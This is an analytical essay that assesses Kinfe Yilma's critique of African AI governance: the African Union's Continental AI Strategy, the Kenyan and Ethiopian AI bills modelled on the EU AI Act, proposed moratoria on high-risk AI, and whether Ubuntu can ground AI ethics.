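Yilma and Wodajo define a strategy as a detailed long-term plan. A strategy does not ordinarily create institutions, so legislation has to follow. They warn that without legislation, African policymakers will be "settling for less" than other regions.

They compare this with the EU, which also began with strategies. The European Commission published its first one in April 2018 and a coordinated plan that December, which hinted at new legislation to fill gaps in safety and liability law. The AI Act followed in 2024. Yilma sees no such progression in Africa, where only Ethiopia and Morocco had announced AI bills when he wrote. The comparison is somewhat early, since the EU took six years and he was writing in late 2025, less than a year and a half after the African Union adopted its Strategy. The difference in the two unions' powers is more serious, because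 the African Union would probably need another treaty to create a binding AI law, and the Malabo Convention is a discouraging precedent.

He also finds no clear route in the Strategy to a treaty or even to soft law, but the text contains more than he allows. In it, the African Union proposes ethics guidelines adapted to African conditions, model AI laws that members can adjust, and a regional instrument on cross-border data transfers. It asks governments to review their existing laws, including those on data protection, consumer rights and competition, and then look for gaps. It also wants independent national bodies that can enforce standards and give victims redress. It does not propose an AI treaty, and it sets no separate date for the model laws. He could more fairly criticize these proposals for being vague.

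Yilma thinks the Strategy's role is inconsistent. In some places it looks like a template for national strategies, because the Union gives its members the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out at home. In others, it looks like a plan for regional institutions, with an ethics board and an advisory board.

The two roles are compatible. The Union describes its approach as "multi-tiered", and European countries had national AI strategies while the EU worked on common rules. The weakness is in the design of the institutions. The ethics board, for instance, would review applications from research groups that want to develop large AI systems with significant effects on African societies. But the Strategy contains no rule requiring groups to apply and no penalty for proceeding without approval, so a company in California could ignore the board.

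### Where members look for models

Yilma also objects that the Strategy encourages members to borrow from abroad. In the section on regulation, the African Union promises to consider "emerging best practices both within the region and globally". Its examples are the EU AI Act, a Canadian act and a British AI regulation. Yilma points out that Canada had not enacted its bill and Britain had not formally introduced any such regulation.

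He is also suspicious of the March 2024 dialogue at the OECD, which Commission officials and drafters of the Strategy attended. The OECD described it as an opportunity for "timely sharing of information and best practices" to inform the Strategy.

This is fairly weak evidence of copying. The Union mentioned African practice as well as foreign practice, and it could hardly have used African examples when no African country had an AI act. The Strategy also lists "Local First" as a guiding principle and names Ubuntu as a value to respect. The OECD meeting shows that the drafters heard foreign advice, but the only way to tell whether they followed it would be to compare drafts from before and after the meeting.

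In the journal issue that Yilma and Wodajo edited, George Ogoh, Damien Eke and Bernd Stahl studied policy in six North African countries and found it increasingly aligned with Europe and North America, and out of step with the more African approach of the Union's Strategy. This complicates Yilma's case because, if they are right, the Strategy is not the cause of the borrowing there. But the finding fits his older complaint that members pay little attention to what the Union writes.

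### The case for writing policy early

Turobov's *Strategic paradox* (2025) is more favourable. It analyses 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024, and argues that the Union uses policy to bring about conditions that don't yet exist. About 590 million Africans have no electricity, and only 37% of the continent's people use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. The Union treats these shortages as a reason to write AI policy now rather than wait for power lines and data centres, and it uses plans and declarations to raise money, build institutions and hold governments' attention.

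On this view, Yilma judges the Strategy by the wrong standard, because a document that persuades a finance ministry to fund an AI institute has achieved something even if it creates no legal duties. Turobov also reads the Union's documents as rejecting regulatory "mimicry", citing a 2022 declaration by cybersecurity experts that Africans need their own philosophy and ethics for AI.

Turobov's evidence, however, consists of what the Union has written, so it can show ambition but not whether that ambition mobilised anyone. He acknowledges this limit. He notes that most of the 99 documents are broader digital policies or communiqués, which suggests non-binding mandates and fragmented coordination, and he warns that vision can become disconnected from the institutions needed to carry it out. He and Yilma largely agree that the decisive test is whether the Union meets the Strategy's early targets.

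### What the Union has done since

The African Union set aside 2025 and 2026 for national strategies, governance frameworks, fundraising and training, and for setting up the advisory board and centres of excellence. It also promised a five-year implementation plan.

Much of what followed was promotion. In February 2025 a Union commissioner presented the Strategy at the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to the African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025). The same month AUDA-NEPAD released a roadmap for AI as a "complementary resource" to the Strategy, but Yilma found only high-level recommendations on governance in it. In May, according to the African Union, it held a policy dialogue at a technology fair in Ethiopia with participants from over 40 African countries.

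The Africa Declaration on AI came out of a summit in Kigali in April 2025, and the African Union and almost all its member states signed it. The signatories backed an African AI Scientific Panel, made up of experts from Africa and its diaspora, to provide research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Yilma sees little new in this because the UN's panel has a similar role. He may be undervaluing it, since a regional panel could give African languages and labour markets more attention than a global one can. The declaration has many more signatories than the Malabo Convention's 16 ratifications, but it is also much easier to sign because it creates no legal obligations.

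The Union is also using its implementation plan to help members write AI into their development plans and harmonise their national strategies, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation*. It has also formed a partnership with Google that includes AI training for public officials. TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates* points out that this is awkward, because Google will help train the civil servants who write procurement rules and digital strategies, and African states may need to regulate the company.

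Harmonisation is still far from complete. The New Times reported that Selma Malika Haddadi, the Commission's deputy chairperson, told a meeting in New York that fragmented rules were creating "barriers instead of bridges". She blamed divergent national policies. Yilma had also predicted fragmentation, but he blamed the Strategy's lack of a clear vision.

It is hard to tell how far the Strategy has influenced governments. The national AI strategies and policies that Yilma and Wodajo list, from eight countries, all predate it. In November 2026, a draft strategy for the East African Community, a regional bloc, was before ministers, according to Whitehead (2026), in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*. Gabon was finalising a national strategy for 2026–2030 that same month, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*. The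 Union had scheduled this kind of work for these years. But 67 countries worldwide wrote AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, before the Union had one, so Gabon might well have written its own without the Union's.

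## Why does he oppose copying European AI law, and is Ubuntu an alternative?

Kenya and Ethiopia have gone beyond strategies and drafted AI laws. Yilma criticises both drafts for following the EU's AI Act, though he has also advised the officials writing Ethiopia's.

### The European model and two African versions

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, so the rules for an AI system depend on how much harm it could do. The EU bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, if companies meet duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Companies have lighter duties for chatbots, mainly to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and none for most other software.

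Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill has the same four levels. A new AI Commissioner would sort systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). The high-risk group covers critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance and policing or other security work. Anyone providing or using such a system would first have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights. Skipping the risk assessment could bring a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both.

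Capital FM's *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026) rightly describes the bill as "in part modelled" on the AI Act. Agriculture is not on the EU's list of high-risk areas, and the EU does not make developers assess how many jobs a system might displace, as Kenya would. The Kenyan bill would also be harder to administer because it relies even more on the regulator's judgement. The EU wrote its bans and high-risk uses into the Act itself, while Kenya would leave the Commissioner to decide which systems pose "severe threats" and a minister to write the detailed criteria.

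Kenya's AI bill is now close to failing. It had its first reading in April 2026, and in August it was still waiting for its second (Mzalendo, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, 2026). In October the Senate's technology committee rejected it because members thought the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry (Ngugi, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). By 4 December the committee wanted the Senate to drop the bill and wait for a national policy (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026).

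Ethiopia's bill is less public. Yilma and Wodajo, who have a draft from August 2025, call it "largely similar in approach" to the AI Act. Four articles prohibit certain AI systems, and others set criminal penalties and define the powers of the regulator, the Ethiopian AI Institute. The Institute also sells AI products, so it is drafting the rules for its own competitors. Kenya's design is better on this point because its Commissioner would head a separate office and need parliament's approval to be appointed. But the president could remove the Commissioner for "incompetence" on a minister's recommendation.

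Ethiopia's parliament does not appear to have passed the AI bill. In July 2026 the country still governed AI in criminal justice through a 2024 policy and general laws on data, cybercrime and electronic evidence, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Ethiopia's emerging AI in criminal justice* (2026). In September the Council of Ministers sent parliament a data governance bill, partly to expand AI research. The Ethiopian News Agency's report of that meeting, *Ethiopia*, lists several other bills but not the one on AI.

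Yilma has commented on the bill directly. According to the University of Leeds' *Dr Kinfe Yilma visits Addis Ababa to address the governance of AI*, he met the Institute's director of legal and policy affairs on a trip one December and January, after his book on global AI governance came out. He gave the drafters detailed comments, which they promised to incorporate before sending the bill on. The university does not report what he recommended. If the drafters kept their promise, the bill may now be less European than the draft he criticised, or it may still follow a European design that he improved but would not have chosen.

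### Two objections to copying

In June 2026, Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, a research fellow at Strathmore University in Nairobi, set out their case in an article for The Conversation that Stuff republished. They agree that Africa needs AI laws but have two objections to how governments are writing them.

The first is that governments don't enforce the digital laws they already have. Many African countries have passed data protection laws but either haven't set up an authority to enforce them or haven't given it enough money. Ethiopia is one of these countries, and its regulator has been slow to start work. Some governments have also failed to fund the institutions they promised in their AI strategies.

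The second objection is that European rules are designed for European conditions, with mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. In much of Africa, regulators have little capacity, a lot of data moves informally, and people have limited means of using their statutory rights. A right to challenge an automated decision, for example, helps only someone who knows that a computer made the decision, can find out who is responsible and can afford to complain. Yilma and Mutung'u object to adopting the EU's approach as a sign of modernity, not to the approach itself.

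They connect the two objections by suggesting that foreign origins are "perhaps" the reason data protection laws work badly. This is the article's weakest step. A data protection law written from scratch in Kenya would need just as many inspectors. Ethiopian prosecutors began using the country's hate speech law soon after it passed, which suggests that enforcement depends more on what a government wants than on where the law's wording came from.

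The second objection is stronger on its own, and the Kenyan committee more or less accepted it. Ngugi points out that many of Kenya's AI developers are start-ups that have thin margins and adapt open-source tools for farming, health or lending. A large company can pay lawyers to document a high-risk system, but a start-up may close instead. Yet the committee proposes waiting for another policy document, and Yilma has long complained that African governments stop at such documents.

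Before lawmakers draft anything, he and Mutung'u want them to find out what AI is doing on the continent. Their questions are roughly these:

- How do technology companies use AI in Africa, and how does information, true or false, spread there?
- Who gains when governments use AI in welfare, policing and public administration?
- Who controls the data that mostly foreign companies collect from African users?
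- Who suffers when a system gets something wrong?
- Whose interests does nobody protect, such as those of people whose languages automated content moderation handles badly?

These are good questions, but they don't lead to any particular law. Ugwumba, in *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*, comes closer by asking for standards a court could test, such as equal minimum pay for outsourced AI workers and domestic workers in equivalent jobs. He also gives a reason to doubt that local authorship is enough. Nigeria wrote its own strategy in 2025, but its drafters took guidance from a Google report that recommends "cloud-first" policies, and they ran the drafting workshop with Meta, Google and Microsoft. On his account, the main danger is that companies help write the plans of the governments that should regulate them, which they can do whether or not those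 governments copy European law.

### Would a moratorium work?

Until lawmakers have a better approach, Yilma and Mutung'u want them to seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive domains such as healthcare. They say Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer in a regulatory vacuum.

"Vacuum" is too strong a word. The Blavatnik School of Government notes that Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law gives people a right to human intervention and a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by automated processing alone. Yilma and Mutung'u could reply that an unenforced right changes little, but the same objection applies to the moratorium they propose, which would also need enforcement.

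A ban would at least be easier to enforce than the AI Act. An inspector would only have to show that a clinic was using a banned system, not judge whether its risk assessment was adequate. A health ministry could stop buying the software for public hospitals. It would have much less control over private clinics, and almost none over a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis on her own phone.

Kenya's experience with Worldcoin, a digital identity company that scans people's eyes, shows the appeal and limits of a ban. The government temporarily banned the company over its handling of personal data, according to the Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. The ban was possible partly because Worldcoin was a single, conspicuous company that met people in person. But a ban on new scans does nothing about data the company already holds. In the journal section that Yilma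 and Wodajo edited, Mutung'u and two colleagues describe several breaches of Kenya's Data Protection Act by Worldcoin, and continuing trouble enforcing the rules on processing and deleting data.

Courts might help where regulators are weak, though they can act only after someone brings a case. Kenya's High Court issued an order in February 2026 in response to an urgent petition about the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI, iAfrica reported.

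The moratorium also depends on the term "high-risk", which Yilma and Mutung'u do not define. It is an EU category, and Kenya's bill applies it to healthcare as well. The EU permits high-risk systems under conditions, while Yilma and Mutung'u would stop them. But a government would still have to decide which systems are high-risk, and sorting systems by risk is the core of the method they want Africans to think twice about. Naming specific uses would avoid this sorting. For instance, a ministry could forbid software from ruling out cancer without a clinician's review.

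Such a rule would also do less harm than a general pause. Where a clinic has no specialist to read X-rays, patients without AI screening may wait a long time or never be screened, and tuberculosis spreads in the meantime. Yilma and Mutung'u discuss the harm a bad system could do but not the harm of going without a good one. They also don't explain what would have to happen for the moratorium to end.

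### The case for borrowing

A country with few specialist drafters can save years by starting from a text that others have already debated. Foreign companies may also be more willing to comply. A developer that sells in Europe already has to prepare risk assessments and technical records, so giving the same documents to an African regulator takes little extra work. If the regulator asks for something quite different, the company may decide not to sell in a small market.

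Vietnam has made the same choice, passing an AI law based on a similar model, and the law firm Rajah & Tann sees signs that Asian rules are converging. African countries may be better placed than most to follow, because many already have data protection laws modelled on Europe's. Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* argues that the EU's data protection regulation laid the foundation for its AI Act and that African governments could take a similar route. It adds that they would first have to rework their data laws, partly to protect the workers who label data for AI companies.

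A government could copy only part of the EU's AI law. It could start with the bans and a public register of high-risk systems, which are fairly cheap to run, and leave the more demanding audits until it had a regulator able to check them. Yilma could accept this with little change to his position, since he objects to borrowing without adapting.

### Epistemic injustice and Ubuntu

Many scholars want African AI policy to start from African ethics instead, most often Ubuntu, a southern African idea usually summed up as "a person is a person through others". Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, argues that Ubuntu is not ready to serve as the basis for AI policy.

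Yilma responds to scholars who charge that Western AI ethics commits epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people as knowers. One kind is testimonial injustice, in which listeners give someone's word less credit because of who that person is. Another is hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts they need to understand their experience or explain it to others. Yilma concentrates on testimonial injustice. On this view, the people who wrote the main AI guidelines ignored African values because they were African, rather than rejecting them on their merits. He sets out the charge without trying to prove it, and asks whether Ubuntu could remedy the injustice.

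Yilma first asks whether Ubuntu has clear principles. Arthur Gwagwa and colleagues list solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, which he finds generic and not especially African. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked states to consider African values in governing AI. It named Ubuntu, "communitarian ethos" and freedom from discrimination, but Ubuntu is itself communitarian, and freedom from discrimination is a universal right. UNESCO's AI recommendation of the same year has a passage on living in "interconnected societies". One of its drafters says they included it to reflect Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism together.

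He then asks whether Ubuntu could guide the design of AI. Engineers can build some values into technology, but they need to know what a value requires, and the well-known summary of Ubuntu, "a person is a person through others", is hard to turn into a specification. Different scholars treat Ubuntu as a worldview, a philosophy or a doctrine, and its meaning differs among southern African societies. The summary became popular only in the early 1990s.

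Finally, he doubts that Ubuntu is pan-African. Its supporters, including Gwagwa and Sabelo Mhlambi, accept that it comes from the south of the continent. Thaddeus Metz, a leading scholar of African philosophy, defines African ethics in a way that leaves out the Arab north. Even in South Africa, the drafters of the post-apartheid constitution mentioned Ubuntu in the interim version and dropped it from the final one. Yilma adds that xenophobic attacks there suggest few people live by it.

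The last point proves little, because Europeans often fail to live up to equality and nobody concludes that equality isn't a European value. The demand for clear principles also holds Ubuntu to a stricter standard than its rivals. "Fairness" was just as vague until lawyers and computer scientists spent years arguing over what it required, and they still disagree. Courts can similarly work out what Ubuntu requires. South Africa's Constitutional Court drew on it in the 1995 judgment that abolished the death penalty. Yilma also counts only values that are "unique" to African communities, and few Western principles would pass the equivalent test.

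### What five governments wrote

Yilma read the national AI strategies of five African countries to see whether governments use Ubuntu. He chose these strategies because they were the only African ones published in English when he wrote.

| Country | Approach to ethics | Trace of Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius (2018) | A call for a code of ethics, with no author or date | None |
| Egypt (2019) | A later charter interpreting UNESCO, OECD and EU guidelines | None |
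| Ghana (2022) | A plan to review and circulate OECD and UNESCO guidelines | None |
| Benin (2023) | A plan for a law on monitoring AI, with a list of "key concepts" | Indirect |
| Rwanda (2023) | A promise of practical guidelines | None |

The survey is good evidence that governments borrow their AI ethics. Ghana's strategy, for example, relies heavily on a 2021 blueprint from Smart Africa, a body that also co-wrote the strategy. South Africa led work on the blueprint, Germany paid for it, and Yilma found no ethical principles in it.

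The survey is weaker evidence about Ubuntu. None of the five countries is on the southern African mainland, where the idea comes from, so Zimbabwe's strategy of March 2026 would be a better test. Yilma suggests that Ghana and Rwanda may have left Ubuntu out because it isn't prominent there. Another possible reason is that digital ministries led the drafting in both countries, and he says such drafters tend to neglect ethics of any kind.

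Benin is his one exception. Its government wants a law requiring officials to assess and monitor AI systems throughout their use, with certain concepts in mind. Some of these, such as fairness, accountability and privacy, appear in most AI guidelines, but Yilma thinks others (people, the planet, peace and solidarity) resemble Ubuntu.

A simpler explanation is that Benin's list draws on international documents. It includes people, planet, prosperity and peace, which are four of the five headings in the preamble to the UN's 2030 development agenda. It also includes solidarity, one of the eleven principles that Anna Jobin and colleagues found in their 2019 survey of AI guidelines worldwide. Yilma also cites a study of Ubuntu in "Benin and Yoruba cultures", but it deals with Nigerian novels, so "Benin" there may well mean the people around Benin City in Nigeria, not the neighbouring republic.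 If so, none of the five strategies draws on Ubuntu, which strengthens his overall finding.

The Benin list also shows what he means by a lack of guidance. If a bank in Cotonou wanted to use AI to approve loans, an official could test for fairness by comparing how often the system rejects women and men with similar incomes. It is much less clear how the official would test for solidarity. A supporter of Ubuntu might suggest checking how a refusal affects the applicant's household, or consulting local savings groups before the bank starts using the system. Those tests are usable, but someone would have to write them into the law.

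Yilma wrongly concludes that, apart from Benin's, no national or continental initiative refers to Ubuntu or implies it. A page earlier, he quotes a passage from the African Union's Continental AI Strategy under which ethics guidelines should respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". He dismisses this as a casual mention and argues that "respect" implies restraint, so that the Union was protecting African values from AI instead of building on them. He may be right about that, but the Strategy still refers to Ubuntu. He is more accurate in his abstract, where he says that such initiatives "rarely" do so.

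His criticism of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is more convincing. In April 2025 the Commission published a draft study on AI and gave the public a month to comment. In the study, experts describe identifying African values as the first step but leave that step to "African stakeholders". Yilma points out that this could exclude the foreign companies that build most of the systems.

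### Replies from Ubuntu's defenders

As Yilma reports their work, Mhlambi, Gwagwa and Abeba Birhane offer Ubuntu as a complement to an AI ethics that focuses too much on the rational individual, so they do not need it to be a complete code for the whole continent. Ubuntu would draw attention to relationships. Individual consent, for example, is a poor safeguard when one person's data reveals something about a whole family or village. Using Ubuntu this way answers Yilma's third question fairly well, since an idea can be useful in Cairo without having come from there. It answers his second only in part, because designers would still need more detailed instructions.

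Nanjala Nyabola, a contributor to the journal section that Yilma and Wodajo edited, shares Yilma's impatience with superficial uses of Ubuntu but draws the opposite conclusion. She wants scholars to look more deeply at African ideas of personhood and of people's dependence on one another and on nature, with particular attention to African women. She also thinks the Continental AI Strategy's ethical demands point in the right direction. She would probably see a list of principles ready for engineers as another case of forcing African thought into a Western form.

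Mujib Jimoh's more practical answer is to base "fair AI" on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a treaty that binds almost every African state, and to bring in values such as Ubuntu through it. This would deal with much of Yilma's complaint because the Charter covers North Africa as well as the south, has a written text, and sets out people's duties to family and community as well as their rights. The African Commission could interpret it for AI case by case. Jimoh admits that enforcement is a problem, though, and the data protection laws have the same problem.

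In the same journal section, Jake Effoduh focuses more on why governments imitate. He calls the habit "normative mimicry" and links it to dependence on outside institutions and limited freedom to set policy. Yilma tends to treat copying as a failure of vision, which lawmakers could correct by thinking harder about local needs. If Effoduh is right, lawmakers may understand those needs and still copy, because the donors and companies they depend on expect familiar rules. A clearer account of Ubuntu would not change that, but domestic funding for regulators and research might.
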